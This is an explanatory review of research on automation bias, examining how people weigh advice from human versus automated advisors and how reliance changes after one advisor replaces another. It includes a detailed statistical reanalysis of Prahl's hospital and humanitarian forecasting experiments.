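# Automation bias after an advisor is replaced: how long it lasts and how quickly reliance recovers

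## What is automation bias, and how is reliance on advice measured?

Automation bias is the tendency to favour advice because a machine appears to have produced it. Psychologists, engineers and forecasting researchers have studied it since the 1990s, in settings from aircraft cockpits to hospital wards. Most of their experiments use the same advisor throughout. But employers sometimes replace advisors, and people who have learned how much to rely on the old one must then decide how much to rely on the new one.

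In *Mortal Versus Machine* (Prahl, 2018), a doctoral dissertation in communication, some participants made twenty forecasts of what a hospital's operating rooms would need the next month, such as the share of latex gloves to order in the smaller sizes. For the first ten, they saw the advice of a doctor with ten years' experience of operating room management. A message then explained that the doctor had not had time to advise on every forecast, and that a program called OptiLytics, built on ten years of the hospital group's data, would advise on the rest. Would they take more of the program's advice than of a second doctor's, and for how long?

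### Two meanings of the term

In the sense relevant to the planner's case, automation bias is the tendency to use advice more when it is labeled as coming from a machine than when equally good advice is labeled as coming from a person. Prahl uses the term in roughly this sense, for a general tendency to trust automated advisors more than human ones, especially in the first trials of an experiment.

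In its older meaning, automation bias is a failure to check. The psychologists Mosier and Skitka coined the term in 1996 for the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a heuristic being a mental shortcut. In a footnote to *A Framework of Automation Use*, a 2001 report for the US Army Research Laboratory, Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues distinguished this shortcut from "bias toward automation", their name for people's initial expectation that machines will outperform human operators. They also wrote that people would probably take the same shortcut with a human aid's decisions.

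*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes several forms of failure to check. An operator makes a commission error by following a wrong cue despite contradicting information. In a 1992 flight simulator study, 75% of pilots shut down the wrong engine on the advice of a faulty automated checklist, compared with 25% of those with a traditional one. An operator makes an omission error by doing nothing because no alert has sounded. Jovchevski and colleagues call automation bias weak when the operator never consults the contradicting evidence, and strong when the operator sees it and follows the machine anyway. They count following a bad cue as automation bias only if such evidence is within reach.

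Researchers disagree about what causes automation bias. Mosier, Skitka and their co-workers attributed it to the wish to save mental effort, while others attribute it to excessive trust in the machine. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) wrote that complacency, a related problem, appears when manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention.

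Experience could therefore weaken the preference for automated advice while making people less likely to check advice from either source. A planner who at first favours the program may learn from feedback that the doctor is just as accurate, and come to follow both equally. By then, the planner may also have stopped looking at the graph of past months before accepting a figure from either one. So a study that finds the preference fading does not show that people have become more careful.

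### Measuring reliance

Reliance is how far people act on advice, whatever they say about it. Researchers mostly measure it with the judge-advisor design, which Sniezek and Buckley introduced in 1995. The judge, who is the person deciding, makes an estimate alone, sees the advisor's estimate, and then gives a final one. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) used a version in which participants estimated the proportions of blue and orange in a pattern, received a machine's recommendation, answered again, and then saw the true figure. This design has an advantage over asking people whether they accept a recommendation, because the first estimate records what the judge would have answered unaided, and the final one can fall anywhere between that answer and the advice.

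The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the planner's first estimate is 40%, the advice is 60% and the final estimate is 50%. The planner has moved 10 of the 20 points toward the advice, so the weight is 0.5. The weight would be 0 if the planner stayed at 40% and 1 if the planner moved to 60%. Prahl calls this ratio SHIFT, following earlier forecasting studies.

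People usually move less than halfway toward the advice they receive. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets from 17,296 people. The average weight given to advice was 0.32 when the description of the advisor suggested poor advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested good advice. A weight of 0.5 is often sensible, because the average of two independent estimates is usually more accurate than either alone.

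In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off the truth. Those who believed it came from an algorithm gave the advice a weight of 0.45, and those who believed it came from other people gave it 0.30. Only the label can explain the gap, yet the people who thought the advice came from an algorithm made better use of it. Automation bias in this sense is a difference in how much people rely on the same advice under different labels, and it can occur even when they rely too little on the advice under both.

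If a judge really does average the advice with their own estimate, the weight they give the advice also indicates how precise they think it is. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) calculates this perceived precision, relative to that of the judge's own estimate, by dividing the weight by one minus the weight. In the photograph experiment, the weights of 0.30 and 0.45 correspond to ratios of about 0.43 and 0.82, so for a typical averaging judge, labeling the same number as an algorithm's would nearly double its apparent precision.

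The ratio is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the divisor is zero. When the advice is close to the first estimate, a small change in the judge's estimate can produce a large weight. For example, a judge who starts at 50, sees advice of 51 and ends at 53 has a weight of 3. If that judge's other nine weights are all 0.4, this trial raises the average from 0.40 to 0.66. Judges also sometimes move away from the advice, which makes the ratio negative.

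Many researchers therefore cut the values off at 0 and 1. Prahl did so after correcting obvious typing errors, and justified the lower limit by arguing that someone who starts at 50, sees advice of 52 and ends at 49 has only ignored the advice. For the upper limit, Häusser, Leder and colleagues (2016) argued in *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* that there was no reason to give advice more than full weight, and they reduced 8% of their values to 1. In *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* only 2.67% of values fell outside the range. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* discarded such cases instead.

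Cutting off extreme values keeps one odd answer from dominating an average, but in studies of recovery it may understate how far reliance drops. A judge who has just received bad advice may deliberately move their next estimate away from the advice, and the cut-off makes that judge look the same as one who merely ignored it. Discarding these cases would be worse, because it removes the strongest reactions from the data.

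Averages can also hide how people use advice. Love and colleagues give the example of a person who ignores the advice on 70% of trials and adopts it completely on the other 30%. The mean weight is 0.3, though this person never compromises between the advice and their own estimate. Earlier work by Soll and Larrick had found such a mixture, with weights clustered at 0, 0.5 and 1. In the colour experiment, a simple averaging model fitted most participants best, so the mixture is not universal. Still, when mean reliance dips after a change of advisor, we cannot tell from the mean alone whether everyone took a little less advice or a few people stopped using it.

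The weight of advice also does not measure trust directly. Prahl treats trust as a state of mind in which a person is willing to take a risk on the advisor, and treats the use of advice as behaviour that may or may not follow from it. In *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* (Rieger, Roesler and Manzey, 2022), participants decided on loans with a recommendation from an artificial intelligence, a conventional decision support system or a human expert. Participants gave the human an average trust rating of 84.7 and the artificial intelligence 76.4, but the source of the recommendation had no detectable effect on how far their decisions departed from it.

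One reason is that people compare an advisor with themselves. Dzindolet and colleagues describe students who searched 200 photographs for a camouflaged soldier and then chose whether their reward would depend on their own answers or on those of an automated aid. Among students who had learned that the aid was far more accurate, 81% still chose their own answers. Some students in these experiments said they trusted themselves more, but others felt a moral obligation to rely on their own work. That second reason was more common among people with a human aid (44%) than among those with an automated one (17%). Labeling an advisor as human or automated can therefore change reliance for reasons that have little to do with how accurate people think the advisor is.

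### What people expect of machines

The leading explanation for why the label matters is the perfect automation schema, the idea that people expect machines to be consistent and nearly faultless, and expect other people to make mistakes but adapt. Dzindolet and colleagues measured these expectations before the photograph task. They warned participants that their aid was not perfect, then asked how many errors it would make in 200 trials. Participants predicted about 14 errors for an automated aid and 46 for a human aid, who was the previous participant.

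This implies that people will use automated advice more at the start, before they have seen how good it is, and abandon it more sharply after an error, because the error contradicts what they expected. Prahl adds that people may also abandon it sharply because they take one mistake by a program as a sign of more to come, since a program presumably cannot learn from its mistakes as a human advisor can.

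The two predictions need not both hold, because someone may expect a lot from a program and still trust it after an error. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes a questionnaire that splits the schema into high expectations and all-or-none beliefs (that automation either works perfectly or does not work at all). Scores on the two parts were only weakly related, and only all-or-none beliefs predicted a loss of trust after errors.

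Some direct evidence also contradicts the schema. In three experiments, on loans, X-ray images and a simulated chemical plant, Rieger and colleagues found that participants trusted human support more than either kind of machine, and reacted no more harshly to a machine's mistake than to a human's. They note that their human was an expert in the subject, unlike the human aids in earlier studies. This is a serious reason to doubt that the schema applies to the hospital case, where the human advisor is an experienced doctor. However, participants rated their trust after working with the advisor, so the ratings provide little evidence about the very first decisions, where the schema predicts the machine's advantage.

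Algorithm appreciation, a term from Logg and colleagues, means that people use advice more when they believe it comes from an algorithm. As a preference, it is very close to automation bias. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency. Writers often apply the term to any dislike of algorithms, but the 2015 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey that made it popular was about people who had seen an algorithm err. In the study's control conditions, as Logg and colleagues note, participants chose the algorithm more often than a human forecaster. *We and It*, Chugunova and Sele's (2020) review of 118 experiments, suggests that part of the remaining conflict between findings comes from who makes the final decision. People accept a machine's support more readily than they hand over that decision, which the human always keeps in the judge-advisor design.

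### What "recovery" can mean after a switch

When the program takes over from the doctor, the program is a replacement advisor and the switch is a different-type replacement. If a second doctor took over instead, the switch would be a same-type replacement. After either kind of switch, saying that reliance "recovers" could mean several things, and each meaning requires a different comparison.

People may rely less on a new advisor at first, because trust tends to grow with familiarity. Prahl expected any replacement to be at a disadvantage because it had no history with the judge, and at a greater one if the type of advisor also changed. Recovery is measured against the weight the judge gave the predecessor's advice in its last trials. If the planner gave the doctor's advice a weight of 0.50 on the tenth forecast and the program's only 0.40 on the eleventh, reliance would recover by returning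 to 0.50. Replacing an advisor with another of the same type shows how much of the drop would have occurred with any new advisor.

Testing whether an initial gap between advisor types closes means comparing reliance on a new automated advisor and a new human advisor at the same point. Suppose reliance starts at 0.55 for a new program and 0.45 for a new doctor, and both are at 0.50 by the third forecast. The preference for the program has disappeared, which shows how long automation bias lasted. But reliance has not recovered, because the average is unchanged and reliance on the program has fallen.

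When the newcomer first gives bad advice, the baseline for recovery is the level of reliance on the newcomer just before the error. Prahl expected the switch to affect the loss of reliance through a contrast effect, in which people judge one thing differently because of what they judged just before. A program that replaced a fallible doctor would seem closer to perfect by contrast, and so would lose more reliance for the same mistake, while a doctor who replaced a program would lose less. The size of the loss doesn't determine how long it lasts. Reliance may fall steeply and recover two forecasts later, or fall slightly and stay down, and an experiment can distinguish these patterns only if enough good advice follows the bad.

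## How long does a preference for automated advice last when the advisor stays the same?

According to Prahl, when the advisor stays the same, the early preference for automated advice fades in some studies as people adjust their reliance to the advisor's accuracy. Prahl's predictions about replacement advisors start from this claim. If it is right, planners might also briefly favour a program that takes over from a doctor. But they might not, because they have already made ten forecasts by then and are no longer new to the task.

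Three older studies provide most of the support for the claim, and Prahl gives trial numbers for only one of them.

### The evidence for an early preference

In *Persuasiveness of expert systems* (1998), Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga studied what 84 people believed about expert systems, which are programs that apply a specialist's rules to a problem. Participants considered expert systems more objective and rational than human advisors when both gave the same arguments. They also thought a problem was easier when the advice supposedly came from an expert system and took the form of "if this, then that" rules. Dijkstra and colleagues point out that such beliefs can influence how people use advice. But we can't infer from these beliefs how far anyone moved toward the advice, or whether a tenth piece of advice would have had the same effect as the first.

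Prahl cites a second study as evidence that people use automated advice more at first, but it fits that claim less well. In *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task* (2002), Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues ran three experiments with nearly 275 students, who had to decide whether an image contained a hidden target. When asked, the students favoured automated aids over human ones, but during the task they were more likely to disuse the automated aid, which means relying on it too little.

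Dzindolet and colleagues explain the discrepancy with the perfect automation schema, which allows both results to be true of the same people at different times. But in the group's camouflaged-soldier task, students chose between their own answers and the aid's only after the last photograph. That single choice could not have shown an early preference, so results of this kind are compatible with a preference that fades but do not demonstrate it.

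In the third study, by Madhavan and Wiegmann (2007), participants searched X-ray images of luggage for weapons. According to Prahl, they completed 200 trials in five blocks, and only the mean of the first 25 trials showed automation bias. These numbers are hard to reconcile, because five equal blocks would hold 40 trials each. The blocks may have been unequal, the researchers may have averaged part of a block, or one of the figures may be wrong. On any of these readings, the preference appeared only in roughly the first eighth to the first fifth of the task. But it may have been even briefer, since a strong preference that lasted only five trials could also produce a biased mean over 25.

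It also matters whether one counts decisions or minutes. In a similar luggage task, described below, 32 images took 11 minutes, and at that pace 25 images would take less than nine. Prahl allowed 45 minutes for twenty forecasts and two questionnaires, or a little over two minutes per forecast, so nine minutes would cover about four forecasts. The hospital planner might therefore need 25 forecasts to lose the preference if it fades with each decision and its outcome, but only four if it fades over time as people get used to the situation. Prahl similarly argues that little can be learned from earlier tasks about how long the preference lasts, because they were so much faster than forecasting.

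Madhavan's doctoral dissertation, which Wiegmann supervised, suggests that whether a preference for automated advice lasts depends partly on how the advisor is described. *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability on Operators' Utilization of Decision Support Systems* (2005) also used luggage screening. The advisor was a person or a program, described as a novice or an expert, and its accuracy was high or low. Participants depended more on the novice program than on the novice person, even though they could see how accurate the advice was. With experts, the preference for the program did not survive its errors, and participants' use of its advice dropped significantly compared with their use of the human expert's. They still said that they trusted automation more, so measuring reliance alone can understate how long the preference lasts.

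### Experiments with a series of questions

More recent experiments use the weight of advice, but they do not always measure change. In Logg and colleagues' photograph experiment, each participant estimated a weight from one photograph and received one piece of advice. The difference between the labels therefore cleanly measures the initial gap, but not whether it would have changed on a second photograph.

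Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence as a task becomes more difficult*, asked participants to estimate the number of people in each of ten crowd photographs, five easy and five hard, shown in random order. The true numbers ranged from 15 to 5,000. After making a first estimate, participants saw advice that supposedly came either from an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or from the average guess of 5,000 other people. In the first experiment, with 530 participants, the source label never changed and the advice was always correct. The algorithm label raised the weight participants gave the advice by about 0.11 on easy photographs and by a further 0.04 on hard ones.

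Bogert and colleagues do not report a test of whether that advantage shrank between the first photograph and the tenth. They controlled for the number of questions already answered, but this only allows reliance to rise or fall over the series by the same amount under both labels. To detect a shrinking advantage, the analysis would also need a term that lets the label's effect change from question to question. Such a test could be run, because the data are public and the photographs appeared in random order, so hard ones did not cluster at the beginning or the end.

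One of their plots may give an informal answer. Its caption says it plots the weight of advice against the number of questions completed so far, and the accompanying text reports that algorithmic advice kept its advantage throughout. If the caption is right, the preference lasted through all ten photographs. But the text describes the second variable as the time people spent on their first estimate, in which case the plot doesn't show how long the preference lasted.

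The same experiment found one difference that may have developed over time. On the first photograph, before any advice had appeared, the two groups were about equally confident in their own estimates and about equally fast. Over all ten photographs, the group with algorithmic advice was more confident in its first estimates and made them faster. Bogert and colleagues conclude that people became more confident in their own guesses as they received algorithmic advice. If so, the effect of the label grew over time, though it was an effect on confidence rather than reliance. The comparison is not strong, because the first photograph supplies only a tenth of the data, so a real difference there could easily have been missed.

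Bogert and colleagues describe no feedback on the true number of people in each photograph. Participants could compare the advice with their own impression, but they had no independent way to discover that the algorithm and the crowd were equally accurate. Even if their preference lasted for ten photographs, that would not show that people keep it once they learn that the two sources are equally accurate. Prahl's participants saw their own error and the advisor's after every forecast, so a preference could disappear in that study and persist in Bogert's without the results conflicting.

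### Comparing earlier trials with later ones

An experiment with feedback after every decision found almost the opposite of a fading preference for the machine. In *Advice Taking from Humans and Machines*, Goodyear, Parasuraman and colleagues (2016) asked 24 people in a brain scanner to look for a knife in X-ray images of luggage. Twelve had a human advisor and twelve had a machine, both described as experts. On each trial, participants saw the advice to search or clear the bag, then the image. They accepted or rejected the advice and learned whether they had been right. They started with $40 and lost 30 cents for each wrong answer.

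The task had two runs of 32 images. The advice was correct on only 60% of trials, and all the errors were false alarms. The advisor recommended searching about nine in ten bags, although only half of all the bags contained a knife.

Across both runs, Goodyear and colleagues found no significant difference in how often people accepted advice from the human and the machine. The groups also treated good advice similarly. In the second run, however, participants accepted bad advice less often from the human than from the machine. The researchers had expected acceptance to fall more for the machine. To explain the result, they point to participants' reliability ratings. Before the task, participants expected the human to be more reliable than the machine and much more reliable than the true figure of 60%. By the end, their ratings of the human had fallen toward that figure.

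This is weak evidence because each group had only 12 people. Goodyear and colleagues say they used a two-tailed test, but the p-value they report for the difference in the second run, 0.040, is what a one-tailed test would give, which counts only differences in one direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Their evidence that acceptance of bad advice changed differently in the two groups is stronger, with a p-value of 0.027. If there was a gap in favour of the machine, it appeared late, after people had become disappointed with the human.

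In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues gave participants simultaneous advice on X-ray images from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Many participants made little use of either. Among those who did use advice, people who liked the automated aid more than the human came to rely on it more, relative to the human, during the first half of the task. In the second half, neither relative liking nor relative trust was significantly related to reliance.

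The result concerns differences between people, so it doesn't show that the whole group preferred the machine. But it suggests that attitudes toward machines have the most influence early on. A preference also may not be strongest on the first trial, since Merritt and colleagues found that these participants moved toward the automated aid over the first half. An experiment that measured only the first two or three decisions would miss this growth.

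Prahl cites a 2014 study by King and colleagues that lasted 12 months, much longer than any laboratory session. Automated health advice and advice from human peers led to similar levels of exercise over that period. However, exercise is only an indirect measure of whether people accepted a particular piece of advice, and an early preference for one source could have appeared and faded without affecting the final result.

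### Why some people prefer the human from the start

Prahl names three studies that contradict any general rule that people begin by favouring machines: Waern and Ramberg (1996), Lerch, Prietula and Kulik (1997), and Önkal and colleagues (2009). The dissertation describes two of them inconsistently. For example, its introduction lists Önkal and colleagues among the studies that support an early preference for automation. But a later chapter reports that they found a preference for human advice over a statistical method, whether people saw the two together or separately. People also made larger or more frequent adjustments to a forecast when it came from automation. The later account is safer to follow because it is much more specific. It makes the study a relevant counterexample, since the study concerns forecasting.

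Prahl suggests that the type of task explains the conflict, but the evidence does not support this well. On this account, people may prefer automation in diagnostic tasks, where the answer already exists, such as finding a weapon in a bag, and human judgment in predictive tasks, where the answer lies in the future. Logg and colleagues, however, found greater reliance on algorithms in forecasts of song popularity and romantic attraction. Prahl also cites a forecasting experiment that found no general preference for human advisors while human and automated advisors both performed well. In the luggage task of Goodyear and colleagues, which was diagnostic, participants expected more of the human.

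The difficulty of a question may affect this preference more than whether its answer lies in the future. In the second experiment by Bogert and colleagues, 514 people each saw five pieces of advice labeled as algorithmic and five labeled as coming from a crowd. On average, the algorithm label raised the weight of advice by about 0.07. This advantage came from the hard photographs, and the effect on easy ones was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers acknowledge that earlier experiments found either no effect of difficulty on this preference or the opposite effect. Their experiment varied difficulty more, using photographs of a few dozen people and photographs of thousands.

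If difficulty does strengthen the preference, the preference could also fade with practice, which usually makes a task easier. A planner who has made fifteen forecasts may rely less on the program because the graphs have become easier to read, without having learned anything about the program or the doctor. None of the experiments above rules this out.

A second possible explanation is the advisor's stated expertise. In the introduction, Prahl says the studies by Lerch and by Waern and Ramberg gave participants no information about the advisors' expertise, and infers that people may be suspicious of a machine they know nothing about. In the later chapter, however, Prahl describes Waern and Ramberg's study as a comparison of "expert" humans with "expert" systems, and predicts that people given no information would instead favour the machine, because they would assume an unknown person was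 a novice.

Madhavan's dissertation supports the second expectation, since participants depended more on a novice program than on a novice person. The preference seems to shift toward the human when the human has strong credentials. In *Who's the real expert here?*, participants chose a route for a military convoy through an area with roadside bombs and insurgents, with advice from a human and an automated advisor. They trusted the human more unless the automated advisor had far greater stated expertise. Goodyear's participants likewise expected more of a human expert than of a machine expert, and participants in the study by Rieger and colleagues gave the human expert higher trust ratings. This pattern would explain why participants tend to favour the machine in laboratory studies where the human advisor is an anonymous student. It is only a tendency, because Prahl reports that the early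 preference for automation was especially strong in studies that described both advisors as experts.

The third explanation is familiarity with technology. In Waern and Ramberg's study, as Prahl describes it, Indian car mechanics rated automated advice as less trustworthy than human advice, while American mechanics did the opposite. Prahl suggests that the Americans were more used to technology. But mechanics in the two countries differ in many other ways. Önkal's participants were also graduate business students who presumably knew forecasting software well, yet they preferred human advice. Prahl answers that they may have known the software well enough to be aware of its flaws. Familiarity can then explain a preference in either direction, so it is of little use for predicting one.

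People's familiarity with language models also limits how far these results apply today. Bogert and colleagues collected their data before conversational language models came into wide use, and most of the other experiments are older. Their participants used an unfamiliar aid for the first time in a laboratory or an online survey. Someone who consults a language model every day has already seen many of its successes and mistakes, so their preference on the first trial of an experiment could come from long experience.

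### Learning, errors and averages

If a preference for automated advice does fade while the advisor stays the same, it may be because people learn how accurate the advisor is. They start with a guess based on the advisor's label and can revise it after each outcome. The initial gap between the human and the machine should then close gradually, and completely only if the two turn out to be equally good. This requires feedback or some other way to judge the advice. The best support comes from Goodyear's experiment, in which participants' ratings of the human moved toward the true accuracy, but there the human had started with the advantage.

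Another explanation is that the preference lasts until the machine makes a mistake. Madhavan's result for expert programs supports this most directly. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), an experiment on how people's trust in automation changes from moment to moment, also supports it, because it found that failures changed trust more than successes did. If this explanation is right, the preference could last for one decision or fifty, depending on when the first error comes.

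Bad advice does not always eliminate the preference, though. In their third experiment, Bogert and colleagues made half of the advice twice as high as the true number. Participants gave this bad advice about 0.11 less weight than good advice when it came from the crowd, and more than 0.14 less when it came from the algorithm. This narrowed the algorithm's advantage over the crowd but did not reverse it. Combining the published estimates gives an advantage of about 0.09 for good advice on easy photographs and about 0.06 for bad advice, but the second figure is only just distinguishable from zero. These figures describe how people treated an implausible number while they were looking at it, not whether they relied less on the algorithm's next piece of advice.

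Averages make it hard to distinguish gradual learning from reactions to errors, even when researchers report every trial. Suppose a program is right 90% of the time, with its errors in random order, and everyone in a group favours it until they see its first mistake. About 41% of them will have seen one after five trials, 65% after ten and 93% after 25. Each person's preference ends abruptly, but the group's average declines smoothly, as it would if people were learning gradually. The preference would be nearly gone by the twenty-fifth trial, which happens to be the point that Prahl gives for Madhavan and Wiegmann's experiment.

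With a less accurate advisor, the same process would end too soon for most experiments to detect. Goodyear's advisors were wrong on 40% of trials. If people dropped their preference at the first error, about 92% of them would have done so within five images, and the preference would almost disappear in an average over 32 images. Some people may therefore have started with a preference even though the experiment found none overall.

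The evidence so far is enough to conclude that a preference for automated advice can be short-lived, but not that it usually is, and it gives no reliable estimate of how many decisions the preference lasts. There is somewhat stronger evidence that the preference fades because people see errors than because they learn from good advice alone. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to line up each person's decisions around the first error that person saw, or keep both advisors equally accurate and free of obvious mistakes until the preference disappeared.

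## Did people briefly prefer a program that replaced a doctor, and how strong is the evidence?

In Prahl's hospital experiment, 308 people made ten forecasts with advice from a doctor or a program, then ten more with a new advisor of either type. The new advisor gave good advice except on the sixth and eighth forecasts after the switch. Participants gave more weight to a program that had replaced a doctor than to a doctor who had replaced a program. The difference averaged 0.093 over the first three forecasts after the switch, and Prahl concluded that it had disappeared by the third. A second group, described in an appendix to the dissertation, showed a difference of about the same size over three forecasts, but Prahl did not report that group's results for each forecast. The claim that the preference disappeared within two or three decisions therefore depends on the original experiment,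 whose figures are too imprecise to establish it.

### How precise are the gaps?

For each of the first three forecasts after the switch, Prahl reports the gap between the two groups and a t value (the gap divided by its standard error), so dividing the gap by t gives the standard error. With 73 people in one group and 82 in the other, a 95% confidence interval (the range of true gaps reasonably compatible with the data) extends about 1.98 standard errors on either side of the reported gap. On the first forecast, the gap was 0.099 and t was 1.603, so the standard error was about 0.062 and the interval extends 0.122 on either side.

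| Forecasts after the switch | Program's advantage | t | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.099 | 1.603 | −0.02 to 0.22 |
| Second | 0.189 | 2.820 | 0.06 to 0.32 |
| Third | −0.010 | −0.171 | −0.13 to 0.11 |
| Average of the three | 0.093 | 2.126 | 0.01 to 0.18 |

Prahl found no significant gap on the third forecast, but this doesn't show that the gap had closed. The interval for the third forecast contains 0.099, the estimate for the first, so the program's true advantage could have been as large on the third forecast as it appeared to be on the first.

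Showing that the gap closed, or at least narrowed, requires testing how it changed between forecasts. Prahl reports no such test for these three forecasts, but the published figures allow a rough one. The standard deviation of people's weights was about 0.36 to 0.42 on single forecasts and about 0.27 for their three-forecast averages, which implies a correlation of about 0.2 between one person's weights on different forecasts. On that basis, the gap fell by 0.11 between the first and third forecasts (interval −0.04 to 0.26) and by 0.20 between the second and third (interval 0.04 to 0.35).

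The fall from the second forecast is the best evidence that the preference faded. It is weaker than it looks because it compares the largest of three gaps with the smallest, and picking the extremes after seeing the results tends to produce a fall.

The later forecasts also suggest that the preference had not simply ended. Over all ten forecasts after the switch, the average weight was 0.553 for the program and 0.490 for the doctor, a gap of 0.063. The first three forecasts account for less than half of that, so the other seven must have had an average gap of about 0.05 in the program's favour. This was despite people's reliance on the program falling more than their reliance on the doctor after the bad advice on the sixth forecast. A gap of 0.05 could be chance. But if people had relied on the two equally from the third forecast on, and had then reacted more strongly to the program's mistake,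 the later average should have favoured the doctor.

Prahl also tested the pattern over all ten forecasts. The gap between program and doctor varied significantly from forecast to forecast (p = 0.014), but those forecasts include the bad advice and its aftermath, so the gap would have varied even if the early preference had held steady until then. Prahl then fitted a quadratic curve, which has a single bend, to determine how long the bias lasted. The result was marginal (p = 0.071). Even a clearly significant result would not have shown when the preference ended, because a smooth curve over ten forecasts cannot distinguish a gap that ended after two forecasts from one that ended after four.

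Prahl ran six tests on the initial gap: one on the three-forecast average, three on single forecasts and two on the ten-forecast pattern. If there were no real difference and the tests were independent, at least one would fall below the usual 0.05 threshold about 26% of the time. The true figure is lower because the tests overlap, but Prahl hypothesized only about "the first trials following replacement" and did not fix the number at three. A strict correction for six tests would lower the threshold to about 0.008. The second forecast, whose t value implies a p-value of about 0.005, would still be significant, but the three-forecast average (p = 0.035) would not.

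The preference would then be established only on the second forecast, whereas the perfect automation schema implies that the gap should be largest on the first. One good piece of advice might have strengthened people's expectations of the program, but the doctor's first piece of advice was equally good.

### Errors in the published figures

Some of the published statistics make the preference look larger than it was. Prahl reports effect sizes as Cohen's d, the difference between group means divided by the standard deviation among individuals. For the three-forecast average, the dissertation gives 0.417, but the means, standard deviations and t value imply about 0.34. The errors are larger for single forecasts, with 0.444 reported instead of about 0.26 on the first and 0.848 instead of about 0.46 on the second. By the usual convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. A researcher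 who used 0.848 to plan a replication would recruit about 23 people per group when about 76 were needed.

According to the hospital study's abstract, people made more use of a program immediately after it replaced a human than immediately after it replaced another program. The only direct test of this that Prahl reports covers all ten forecasts, not just the first few. The averages were 0.553 and 0.487, with a t value of 1.404 and a p-value of 0.074. These figures contain another error, because a t of 1.404 would give a p-value of about 0.16. The means and standard deviations imply a t of about 1.80, which matches 0.074, so the t value is probably a misprint. The difference isn't significant either way.

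### The previous advisor as another explanation

Even a precisely measured gap would be hard to interpret, because the two groups differed in both their current and previous advisors. One group had switched from a doctor to a program, and the other from a program to a doctor. People may have relied more on the program because it was a program, or because they would have relied more on any new advisor after ten forecasts with a doctor.

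The groups with same-type replacements help to separate these explanations. Prahl gives the average weight for all four groups over the ten forecasts after the switch:

| | New advisor is a program | New advisor is a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Previous advisor was a program | 0.487 | 0.490 |
| Previous advisor was a doctor | 0.553 | 0.518 |

Prahl's test of the initial preference compares people who switched from a doctor to a program with people who switched from a program to a doctor. Over ten forecasts, the first group gave advice 0.063 more weight, but about three quarters of that gap is associated with the previous advisor. Averaged over both kinds of new advisor, people who had previously had a doctor gave advice 0.047 more weight than people who had previously had a program. The remaining 0.016 is the advantage of a new program over a new doctor, averaged over both kinds of previous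 advisor.

Neither part is distinguishable from zero, since each has a standard error of about 0.024. Still, the table gives little evidence that people preferred the new advisor because it was automated. Among people who had just had a doctor, the program's advantage over a second doctor was 0.035 (interval roughly −0.04 to 0.11). Among those who had just had a program, there was practically no difference.

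These are averages over ten forecasts, but the preference Prahl describes was concentrated in the first two. Prahl reports no test of the same-type groups on the first three forecasts alone, so the reported tests can't show whether the early gap has a different explanation from the later one.

### Was there a preference before the switch?

Nobody had a previous advisor during the first ten forecasts, so this problem does not affect a comparison between program and doctor in those forecasts. Participants showed no sign of automation bias there, giving the doctor's advice an average weight of 0.543 and the program's 0.500 (p = 0.051).

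That slight preference for the doctor may be due to chance. In *Understanding algorithm aversion*, Prahl and Van Swol had earlier found no general preference for human forecasting advice. According to *Does algorithm aversion occur in advice taking?*, a conference abstract, most judge-advisor studies find either a preference for algorithmic advice or no difference, and the few that find a preference for human advice have methodological problems. The abstract also reports a preregistered experiment designed to create the best conditions for algorithm aversion, in which participants still relied more on the algorithm.

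An average over ten forecasts could also hide a brief early preference for the program, but only if the later forecasts outweighed it. If the program had begun with the same three-forecast advantage it had after the switch, the doctor would have needed an average advantage of about 0.10 on the other seven to produce the published result. This is possible, since two of those seven followed bad advice, but it would have required a strong and lasting reaction to that advice. Comparing the first three forecasts of the session would show whether there was an early preference, but Prahl does not report that comparison.

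The previous advisor might matter simply because people who started with a doctor already relied more on advice before the switch. They gave advice 0.043 more weight in the first half and 0.047 more in the second, whichever type of advisor they had by then. They may have formed a habit of relying on advice and carried it over, or random assignment may by chance have put more willing advice-takers in those groups. Prahl's comparison after the switch does not adjust for how much each person had relied on advice before it. If a difference of about 0.045 was already present, the switch to a program would have to explain only about 0.05 of the three-forecast gap of 0.093, and a gap of that size could easily be chance.

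### The humanitarian forecasts

The dissertation's third study is only partly a new test, because about half its data come from the original experiment. Its 308 hospital forecasters are the same people, in groups of the same sizes. The 367 new participants saw the same graphs with a different story, in which they decided, for example, how to divide a food shipment between two refugee camps in Uganda. After each forecast, a message converted their error into an estimated number of deaths, at 100 deaths per percentage point. The hospital forecasters had seen a cost in dollars instead.

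Prahl intended the humanitarian task to have no demonstrably right answer, so that people might prefer a human advisor, but it mainly changed the stakes. On a seven-point scale, agreement that the task was about human life averaged 5.6 among the humanitarian forecasters and 2.9 among the hospital forecasters. Agreement that there were no right answers averaged only 2.6 and 2.3, respectively, which is unsurprising because both groups saw their exact error after every forecast.

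The type of advisor had no significant effect on average reliance over the ten forecasts after the switch (p = 0.602), and neither did the combination of task, new advisor and type of replacement (p = 0.418). Prahl concluded that replacement had not affected the use of advice. Prahl chose not to analyse single forecasts, reasoning that with so many possible comparisons this would be "making something out of nothing".

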